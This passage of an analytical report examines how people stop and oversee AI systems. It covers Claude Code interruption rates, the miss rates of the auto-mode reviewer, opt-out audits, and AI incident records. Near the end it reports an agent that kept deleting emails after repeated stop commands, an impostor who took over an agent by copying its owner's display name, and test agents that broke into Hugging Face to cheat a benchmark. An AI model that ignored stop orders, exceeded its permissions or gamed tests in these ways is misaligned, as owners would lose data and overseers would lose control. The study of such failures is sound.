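0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%

If they never interrupt an auto-approved turn but interrupt 15% of the others, the overall rate is the same:

0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 15% = 9%

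The published rates would therefore fit users who watch their auto-approved sessions closely, and also users who ignore them.

Experience may not have caused the change, either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day, and they may have worked differently from the start.

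Most interruptions were probably not emergencies. Anthropic used Claude to classify why people interrupted. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Dangerous actions by the agent were not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

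### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Like Morae's pauses, these questions cannot replace a stop control. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

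Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

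### The 93% approval rate and auto mode

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic warns that constant prompts cause approval fatigue, and some laboratory evidence supports this. But the acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how carefully people decide, because most requests are harmless. If ten of 1,000 requests were dangerous, the 70 that users refused could include all ten or none.

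Anthropic responded with auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with automatic review. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without review. For riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, another AI model compares the action with the user's instructions and a list of blocking rules. This reviewer does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders each flagged action.

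Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it misses more of the dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes excessive actions that nobody noticed.

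In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but allowed it after wrongly concluding that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

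Auto mode also works as an automatic stop control. When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system halts the agent and refers the matter to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead. Harmful actions that the reviewer misses, such as a deletion, do not count toward these limits.

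Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than turning off all approval prompts, but arguably worse than careful approval by hand. It is unknown how many users approve actions that carefully.

### Stepping in when needed, or no longer looking

Anthropic believes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Data from its employees partly support this. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task can succeed while causing unnoticed damage.

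The Decoder, a news site, stresses instead that experienced users give agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. This could be because the agent was doing well or because nobody was looking, and the reason may differ between users, or between one user's routine and important tasks.

The interruption rate does not measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. Suppose independent reviewers examined 1,000 turns and found 30 that users should have stopped. If users interrupted 90 of the 1,000 turns, their interruption rate would be 9% whether they caught 27 of those 30 or only three, but they would be supervising well only if they caught 27.

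Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading users' sessions, so a study of how users interrupt agents would probably need volunteers. It should record how long each person took to interrupt after the first mistake, since a late interruption may save very little. It should also report auto-approved sessions separately and follow the same people over time. Planting test faults would also help.

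Anthropic concludes from its data that lawmakers should not require human approval of every action. That conclusion is reasonable, given how often people approve bad requests in experiments, but the company also has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that would slow its product. Its data support the case against requiring approval more strongly than they show that monitoring works.

The findings may not apply to people in other jobs, because Claude Code's users mostly do software work. They can test what the agent produces, compare versions and often undo a change. Someone who uses an agent for legal or medical work may need considerable expertise to notice its mistakes.

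Claude Code is also the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields. Comparable figures on interruptions do not appear to exist for the other 29 agents, including the four without a documented stop control.

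## What audits and experiments show about opt-out controls

Businesses do not have to offer California's opt-outs from automated decisions until 1 January 2027, so there is little to audit yet. The closest evidence concerns an older right under the same law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, to stop a business from selling or sharing one's personal data. Both opt-outs use a link and a form, and both give the business 15 business days to comply. But a business that honours an opt-out from automated decisions also has to find a person to decide instead, so these opt-outs may fail more often than data opt-outs do.

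### From finding the link to checking the result

To audit an opt-out, a researcher finds the control, submits a request, waits for the deadline and checks whether the company has stopped using the data. Most audits leave out at least one of these steps, usually the last.

For *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) started with 1,000 popular websites, found an opt-out link on the homepages of 542, and kept the 330 that were probably subject to the law. In March 2024, one researcher tried to opt out at each of these sites under an invented Californian identity, while software recorded her clicks and took screenshots. The team then waited for results, following up any emails for two months.

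The sites resolved 245 of the 330 requests (74.2%). At 37 sites (11.2%), the researcher could not submit a request, most often because the page was broken or the site told her to phone or send an email. At the other 48 sites (14.5%), the request was left unfinished or its outcome was unclear. The 74.2% figure relies on what the sites reported. Of the 245 sites, 193 confirmed the opt-out, but the person named in the requests did not exist, so the confirmations do not show that any sale of data stopped.

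The same method would work for the off switch of an AI assistant in an email program. An auditor could find the switch, turn the assistant off and monitor whether the program still sends the text of emails to the model. A switch that only hid the assistant's icon would fail the audit because the program would still send the text.

### Controls that are hard to find

Masood and Ikram (2025), in *Unveiling Usability Challenges in Web Privacy Controls*, used a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, to examine 18,628 sites. They judged privacy controls by five criteria:

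- awareness: how visible the control is
- efficiency: how many clicks it takes to reach
- comprehension: whether the text comes in several languages and has a table of contents
- functionality: which topics it covers, such as cookies or email
- choice: whether it offers real options and explains them

The crawler found privacy settings on only 7.3% of the higher-ranked sites when it visited without an account. Of the consent prompts, 38.8% offered only an "accept" button. The fitness company Fitbit had a clear privacy policy, but its privacy settings were five clicks away.

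The crawler probably missed some controls. It found a privacy policy on only 53.5% of the higher-ranked sites, which seems low. It also registered at only 828 of the 4,070 sites that offered accounts, so the study has little data on settings that only account holders see. None of the five criteria tests whether a control works; the one called "functionality" measures the range of topics.

### What data brokers did with the requests

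Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Many of these people have never heard of the brokers and would not think to look for their opt-out links.

In late 2025, van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues sent opt-out requests to 358 data brokers registered in California (*Let My Data Go*, 2026). About 22% tried to verify the person's identity, which the law forbids for opt-outs. Another 14% gave no answer or confirmation, and 12% answered after the deadline. One broker sent a link to a page that read "You have already chosen to opt-in". Three began sending marketing emails to the addresses on the requests.

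These rates leave out about 30% of the brokers in the state's registry (152 of 510, after removing duplicates from 535 entries) because the team could not submit requests to them. Of these, 82 demanded information that the researchers could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number. A real person could have supplied some of this information, though perhaps unwillingly. Another 67 had a website that was down, a faulty form or no contact details, and most of these problems would have stopped anyone.

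A computer science student took about 20 hours to send the 358 requests. California now has a platform, DROP, that lets a resident send one request to every registered broker, which should save most of that time. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check DROP at least every 45 days. Van Kempen and colleagues finished their audit before that duty began, so they could not test whether brokers act on DROP requests.

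They suggest checking the result by opting out under a real identity, then asking the broker for the data it holds. But they report that over 40% of brokers did not respond to such requests in an earlier audit, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025).

Even submitting an access request can be difficult. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) went through the request procedures of 456 data brokers, stopping just before submission. They checked 100 by hand and used an AI agent for the other 356. Unnecessary barriers, such as a demand for government identification, appeared in 55.6% of the procedures checked by hand and 48.6% of those the agent completed.

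The agent cost about $0.52 per broker, which makes frequent audits affordable. However, on the 100 brokers that the researchers had checked themselves, it detected only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information. It was much better at spotting extra steps and distracting buttons. An automated audit could therefore give a good result to a company that hides its opt-out well.

### Steering people towards consent or privacy

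People who find an opt-out control may still not make a considered choice. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with British participants, who thought they were judging the look of eight news sites. Each site opened with a request for permission to track them. The request screens combined three design tricks: selecting one answer in advance, colouring it blue, and hiding the other answer behind "Manage options". The tricks favoured agreeing in one experiment and refusing in the other.

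| | Steered towards consent | Steered towards privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 228 | 255 |
| Requests accepted | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| Participants who varied their answers | 4.0% | 36.1% |
| Choices remembered wrongly | 2.6% | 15.3% |
| Average feeling of control, out of 100 | 31.8 | 39.6 |

The tricks that favoured consent made no clear difference, because nearly everyone agreed even on a neutral screen. Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of such screens have trained people to click "agree". Steering people towards privacy did change behaviour. Selecting refusal in advance doubled the odds of refusing, which would raise a 40% refusal rate to about 57%. Hiding the "agree" option multiplied the odds by about two and a half. The blue button had no clear effect.

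Choices in the second experiment are not reliable evidence of what people wanted. In both experiments, participants said about 40% of the time that they had not read the text at all. They also misremembered far more of their choices when the design favoured refusal, so some had probably refused without noticing. Neither a company's reported opt-out rate of 2% nor a high refusal rate under a default that favours refusal would therefore show whether customers object.

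In both experiments, hiding an option slightly raised people's feeling of control, whichever option was hidden. Perhaps the words "Manage options" suggest control. The average ratings are less reliable, because the slider started at "not at all", which may have lowered them. Still, the result fits Yan's experiment on permission rules, where the feeling of control was also a poor indicator of actual control.

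### Refusing a face scan at the airport

The most direct evidence on refusing an AI system comes from US airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses facial recognition at checkpoints. The programme had reached more than 250 airports by May 2025. The agency says travellers can decline. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply To Fly?*, by Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, draws on accounts from hundreds of travellers, mainly from March 2024 to June 2025.

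According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% of the travellers received no verbal notice of the opt-out from an officer, and half did not report seeing a sign. In Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), Buolamwini says that 74% did not know they could opt out. If these figures describe the same people, at least 24% saw a sign but did not know they could opt out. The signs may have been unclear, or people may not have stopped to read them.

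Knowing about the right may not be enough either. *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, cites the report's finding that 51% were "unable or too uncomfortable" to opt out. Unlike a website visitor, who can refuse in private, a traveller has to refuse in front of an officer who can delay her, with a queue behind her and a flight to catch.

The Algorithmic Justice League wants the TSA to halt the scans, and it gathered the accounts through its own campaign, so the percentages may not hold for travellers in general. People who respond to such a campaign probably dislike face scans more than most travellers do, which could inflate the 51%. But they are also more likely to have heard of the opt-out, so the 74% could be too low.

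EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, backed a Senate bill that would write the opt-out into law and prevent the TSA from making the scans compulsory. This would make the right harder to withdraw, but many travellers would probably still not know about it unless officers also had to mention it.

### One signal for every website

An opt-out link works for only one site and often requires a form. Of the 292 sites where Tran and colleagues successfully submitted a request and had something to opt out of, 177 asked for personal details. The Global Privacy Control, a browser setting, takes much less effort. People switch it on once, and the browser then sends each site they visit a request not to sell or share their data. Businesses covered by California's law must honour it.

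Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) tested the signal's effect in *PrivAudit*. In mid-2025 they browsed from California, visiting 998 sites under several browser settings and counting targeting cookies, the small files that advertisers use to recognise a browser. The table shows how much each setting reduced the number of these cookies.

| Browser setting | Sites covered by the law | Sites not covered |
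|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track, an older voluntary signal | 34% | 44% |
| Blocking third-party cookies | 28% | 41% |
| Global Privacy Control | 55% | 56% |
| Ad blocker | 83% | 93% |

The legally binding signal worked no better on sites that had to obey it than on sites that didn't, probably because both use the same advertising software, which responds to the signal wherever it runs. Of the targeting cookies set by third-party scripts, 58% came from only ten scripts. If this explanation is right, persuading a few large advertising companies to honour a signal could achieve more than pursuing websites one by one.

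The ad blocker did best because it does not need the site's cooperation, just as revoking an agent's credential does not need the model's.

Some sites that claimed to honour the signal set as many targeting cookies with it on as they had before. This was true of 43 (39%) of the 110 sites that made the claim and still set targeting cookies with the signal on. That percentage makes compliance look worse than it was because it leaves out sites that stopped setting them altogether. Among all 151 sites that made the claim and had cookie data, the share is 28%. Dawoud and colleagues stress that these patterns do not prove violations. The law restricts the sale and sharing of data, not the use of cookies, so a site could keep setting cookies but stop selling or sharing the data.

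### What a signal for automated decisions would need

The accounts clerk in Fresno, who applied to three employers, might like a similar setting to refuse automated hiring decisions everywhere. It would be harder to design because employers make decisions about people, and the Global Privacy Control identifies only a browser. If she browses the vacancies on her phone and applies by email from a laptop, the employer has to match the refusal sent from her phone to her application. The refusal would be more reliable if it were included in the application and sent with it to every contractor that scores applicants.

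The signal would need to specify which decisions it covers, because the clerk may object to software screening her job application but want an instant automated decision on a loan. It would also have to arrive before the screening software runs. A central register like DROP would solve the problem of identifying her, but employers who checked it only every 45 days could screen her application before they saw her opt-out.

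California's exceptions let many employers refuse an opt-out. The employer's system would therefore need to reply to the clerk's signal, stating whether it accepts her opt-out or which exception it claims. Without a reply, she could not tell a lawful refusal from a signal that nobody had read. She would also need protection from being marked down for opting out, since the employer would learn of her objection before anyone had opened her file.

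Checking compliance would be harder too. Dawoud and colleagues could count cookies from their own browser, but scoring software runs on the employer's or a supplier's servers. An auditor would need the employer's records, or would have to submit matched test applications with and without the signal and compare how the employer handled them.

### Annoying designs and unlawful ones

People who work in enforcement are selective about which dark patterns they treat as a case for the regulator, so not every one in these audits would qualify. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine practitioners in and around European enforcement. One, at a consumer protection agency, said that "even the mentioning of a dark pattern doesn't mean anything to me". This practitioner cared whether a particular screen broke a particular provision.

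Part of the reason is that regulators have limited capacity. The same official remarked that they could not fine 30,000 businesses in 100 years, so they choose a few cases and need evidence that will hold up in court. A screenshot is often not enough. To prove that a "low stock" warning is false, for example, they may have to ask the company what is in its warehouse. Opt-out confirmations pose the same problem, because only the company's records show whether it stopped selling the data.

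Some of the opt-out designs in the Californian audits break explicit rules, including pages that do not load and identity checks. The state fined Ford $375,703 over excessive verification in its opt-out process. It is less clear whether a long procedure breaks the law, which requires only "minimal steps". Tran and colleagues treated more than nine clicks as excessive, but they derived that limit from the average in their own sample, and a company could argue that ten clicks is minimal for its form.

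A small change in the rules can make vague replies to opt-out requests easier to challenge. In Tran and colleagues' audit, such replies accounted for 35 of the 48 unfulfilled requests. They were lawful because California then let businesses choose whether to confirm an opt-out. The regulations now require businesses to give people a way to confirm that their request has been processed. If a site answers only "Thank you for your submission", an official now has to argue only that the reply does not tell people whether the business has processed their request, rather than that the wording is manipulative.

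## What recorded incidents show about stopping AI

Incident records show what people did after an AI system caused harm or nearly did, whereas audits test controls that researchers chose in advance. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue drawn largely from news reports, to find out how often anyone stopped the system.

### How two AI models coded the incidents

When Perez copied the database in May 2026, it held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then applied the rules to the other 1,400. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded each incident from the same reports. They first classified whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

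The models agreed on 91% of incidents for the first question, 80% for what stopped the system and 60% for feasibility. Perez ruled on the disputed incidents that involved agentic systems or physical harm. For the other disputes, he applied six written rules and, if those didn't settle the answer, defaulted to the one less favourable to his argument. He also checked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

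An incident counts as a stop only if something interrupted the system or its deployment before the harm was complete. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. An investigation and litigation followed, but the incident does not count as a stop because nothing had interrupted the car.

The rule is harder to apply to a whole fleet. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Perez counts that as a stop. He doesn't count a Silicon Valley shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one colliding with a small child. Both decisions took the machines out of service after the harm was done, so it isn't obvious why he classifies them differently.

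### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
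| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The first row includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. The second row includes California's suspension of the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company. The third row includes a Brazilian court's order to halt facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the AI was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. He judged that in 506 of those 632, someone had the technical means but nobody had the legal authority to use them or compel their use. In the remaining 126, the technology was lacking.

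Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Journalists documented its racial skew and defendants challenged it, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. Such gaps are unsurprising because only seven of the forty AI instruments he surveyed contain a binding stop requirement.

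### Agentic systems lacked the technology, or nobody used it

The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, along with software agents, but not automatic emergency braking.

| | Non-agentic tools | Systems that assist a human decision | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
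| Stop available, nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Stop absent, legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Stop absent, technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

In 30 of the 35 incidents where an agentic system lacked a stop, the missing element was technical. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so this result applies mainly to machines that move. Similarly, the missing element was legal in only 20% of the gaps for physical harms, compared with 83% to 92% for informational, societal and economic harms.

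"Missing technology" can mean a missing way to detect hazards, not just a missing off switch. The Tesla had working brakes but, like the mall's robot, could not detect the hazard in time, and a red button on either machine would hardly have helped. Similarly, in the earlier calculation on deleted files, noticing the problem sooner saved far more than a faster switch did.

The row for unused stops is not in Perez's paper, but it follows from his figures by subtraction. Of the 82 agentic incidents that were not stopped, 47 involved a system with a stop control that nobody used. Unused controls were therefore a more common failure than missing ones among agentic systems, whereas they accounted for about a third of all 972 unstopped incidents. A law requiring every agentic system to have a stop control would not have helped in those 47 incidents unless it also led someone to use the control.

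### Why people stopped agentic systems more often

The table partly explains why people stopped agentic systems more often (in 32% of incidents, against 18% for non-agentic systems) even though agentic systems so often lacked the technology. A stop was available, whether or not anyone used it, in 85 of the 120 agentic incidents (71%) and 345 of the 883 non-agentic ones (39%). When one was available, people used it about 45% of the time in both groups, so the difference in stopping rates comes from availability.

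One plausible reason is that vehicles and robots usually have an identifiable operator who can stop them, and sometimes a permit that a regulator can suspend. A deepfake that is already circulating has neither. But availability explains at most part of the difference, because systems that assist a human decision had an available stop just as often (72%), and people used it only 32% of the time. People may be more alarmed by a car in the wrong place than by a bad risk score.

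Perez suggests that agentic systems may be stopped more often because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines really are more dangerous, but he says his evidence cannot show which. The type of harm doesn't account for the difference, since the odds of a stop were still about three times higher for agentic systems than for non-agentic ones after he controlled for it.

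The way incidents get into the database may also inflate the rate for agentic systems. For example, the Pony.ai entry is titled "California Regulator Suspended Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit". If the suspension was what made the news, the incident is in the database because somebody stopped the system.

### The two cases of resistance

Perez labels only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting being stopped, and neither is convincing.

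In the first incident, in April 2022, police in San Francisco pulled over an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. An officer tried the door, failed to open it and walked back towards his patrol car. The taxi then drove across the intersection and pulled over again. Police issued no citation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 175* says the car reportedly "bolted off", but the automated classification on the same page labels the event unintentional and places it under lack of capability or robustness. *Self-driving robotaxi caught on video speeding away from San Francisco police* (Marioni, 2022) quotes Cruise's explanation that the car yielded to the police and then moved to the nearest safe location "as intended".

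If Cruise is right, the car was moving to a safe place to stop, as a well-designed vehicle should. The officers had no way to tell this from an escape, which is a design fault, but a different one from resistance. Perez's coding is also awkward here, because it counts this incident among the 32 built-in technical stops as well.

The second case is xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Perez writes that Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and restored the earlier version. If that explanation is right, Grok was following an unauthorized instruction rather than resisting its operators. The automated classification of *Incident 1072* in the AI Incident Database also lists a human as the main cause and the harm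 as intentional.

Perez classifies Grok as never stopped, but heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem was resolved after a few hours. Microsoft took longer to withdraw Tay, which Perez counts as a stop.

The record may therefore contain no clear case of a system resisting shutdown. This is somewhat reassuring given the high rates of resistance in staged shutdown tests, but less so than it seems. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, most of which were vehicles or other machines that caused physical harm, and in many incidents nobody tried to stop the system.

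### Stops and harms that never reach the record

The 80% figure describes only recorded incidents, so it is not the probability that a harmful AI system will keep running. Suppose that systems go wrong 1,000 times and staff quietly halt them in 900 cases. If the other 100 cases become public and the system is never stopped in 80 of them, the database will show that 80% were never stopped, although the true share is 8%. The database accepts near misses, so it includes some early halts, but nobody knows how many. Claude Code's users interrupt the agent in 5% to 9% of turns, and hardly any of those interruptions would be reported in the news.

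Built-in stops are probably the most underreported. A regulator's order is public and often newsworthy, while an automatic cut-off that works within a second leaves nothing to report. The finding that only 13% of stops were technical is therefore weak evidence that technical stops rarely work. It is better read as a description of harms that became public, where the built-in control had usually failed or never existed and an institution had to step in.

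The record also misses many harms. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its coverage as a fraction of what happens, since incidents are underreported. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that databases built on news stories favour novel, emotive or deadly events over technical ones. They instead searched posts on X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI conversations, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that they class as related to scheming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

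Those 698 cases include agents ignoring an instruction, getting round a safeguard and lying to a user, so the figure is not a count of agents refusing to stop. People also tend to post the most striking examples. Even so, software agents clearly misbehave far more often than one would guess from Perez's 120 agentic incidents.

### The rule for deepfakes

The claim that most gaps are legal depends heavily on one coding rule, which required the models to code harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez's reason is that victims mainly need someone to have a legal duty to take the content down, and a remedy that works across borders. He also notes in the coding rules that reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably have coded many of these gaps as technical.

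Perez tests this by reversing the 78 cases that the rule settled when the models disagreed. The legal share then falls from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on where the cases go. But the models also applied the rule themselves as they coded. Claude's reasons invoke it in 331 of the 506 legal gaps, Codex's in 322 and both models' in 249. The number in which at least one of them invoked it is

331 + 322 − 249 = 404

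Leaving out the 249 lowers the legal share to 67%. Leaving out all 404 lowers it to 45%, with 102 legal gaps and 126 technical ones. This is a severe test, because Perez identified these cases by searching for words in the models' explanations, and some would count as legal gaps under any rule. Still, the legal majority depends partly on how he classified deepfakes, as he acknowledges.

The finding on agentic systems does not have this problem, since only five of its 35 gaps were legal, but 35 is a small sample. Perez also had not planned the breakdown in advance, and the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

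### How much the coders' disagreements matter

When most incidents have the same answer, two coders will often agree by chance, so even 80% agreement may partly reflect chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.47 on whether AI was central, 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility.

Human experts may not do much better. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers classified ten incidents from the same database, with agreement scores of 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for level of legal risk. The measure differs slightly and the sample is very small, but the comparison suggests that thin news reports and vague categories cause much of the disagreement.

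The finding that most recorded harms continued without a stop holds up well despite disagreements between the two models that coded the incidents. The share is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and about 86% if the disputed cases are coded the other way. Stops also become more common as autonomy increases in those 677 incidents.

The distinction between unused and absent stops is much less reliable. Suppose a company could switch off its own chatbot but nobody could require it to. The stop could be classed as unused, because the company had one, or as absent, because the public did not. The models' labels differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, and Perez counted the unresolved ones as unused by default. He settled disputes over agentic systems himself, so the count of 47 unused stops on those systems may depend partly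 on how he made the distinction.

### Agents that kept going, and one that could not stop

The record is also going out of date quickly. Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents 1471 to 1618, including a group in which agents acted on accounts, money and infrastructure. Most of these came too late for Perez's study.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators had approved, or tried to. Seventeen became public after May 2026. In 13 of the 22, the agent carried on rather than stopping or asking for help. In most of these cases no one had told the agent to stop, so carrying on was not the same as resisting. Five reports do not mention stopping. Only one incident happened in ordinary deployment, when an agent deleted a production database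 in July 2025. The rest came from tests and training, where developers watch more closely and give agents harder tasks.

Some of the agents stopped or tried to stop. Google's Gemini stopped all three of its intrusions into outside systems after recognising that the targets were real. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error blocked the command, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

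## Four cases in which stopping failed or went too far

Four cases from 2026 have enough published detail to reconstruct who tried to stop the system, what they pressed and how long it took, which database entries seldom record. Two of the cases involve the same agent software, which kept going after its owner told it to stop in one case and shut down when an impostor told it to in the other.

### Summer Yue's inbox

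OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a person's files, email and messaging apps. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, ran it on a Mac mini. OpenClaw had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so in February she gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

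The real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then began trashing and archiving emails in bulk.

At 6:00 pm the Meta researcher asked the OpenClaw agent to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Nothing she typed on her phone stopped it. She had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*. Killing the processes on the computer stopped the agent, which had by then removed hundreds of emails.

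Compaction is a plausible reason for the lost instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw adds a set of instruction files to the model's input on every turn and prompts the agent to save anything important before compaction. A rule in one of those files is therefore in the input every turn, whereas a rule typed into the chat survives compaction only if the agent saves it or the condensed version keeps it. This fits Yue's account but doesn't confirm it. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, notes that the public record doesn't establish her exact setup or the cause.

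Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because they were new. They may have waited in a queue while the agent's commands ran, or the model may have read them and carried on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, says the agent ignored Yue's commands, which assumes that the model had read them. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence of what was in the model's input during the deletions.

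Whichever explanation is right, it would have helped to have a stop word that the surrounding program acts on before the model sees it, and to give the agent narrower access. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default use every file, credential and service on the machine. With read-only access to her email, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them, so losing the instruction would have been harmless. Moving the instruction into one of the permanent files would be a weaker fix, because OpenClaw agents can edit those files.

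### The copied display name

Shapira and colleagues ran their own OpenClaw agents on isolated machines for two weeks and gave them email accounts and a private server on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and kept administrative control. The team encouraged the twenty researchers who took part to try to break the agents.

One of them, who did not own the agent, changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. This failed in the channel where he had already been talking to the agent. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted him as its owner. It complied when he told it to shut down, and it handed over administrative control.

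The control in this case was an ordinary chat message, so anyone who could write to the agent could send it. The only check on authority was a display name, which any user can change. A Discord account also has a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and a program could compare that ID with the owner's before passing on a privileged command. Closing this gap doesn't require a new standard, although Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

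Agents can accept a stranger's request to pause without a strict identity check, but they should require one before deleting files or granting new powers, as with restarts. If the impostor had only been able to pause the agent, the owner would have lost some working time. The serious damage came from the impostor's other powers, since someone with administrative control can lock the real owner out.

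Yue's case has a similar weakness, although it looks like the opposite failure. In both cases, a person's authority over the agent depended on how a model handled text in a chat.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated over an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators were from METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research.

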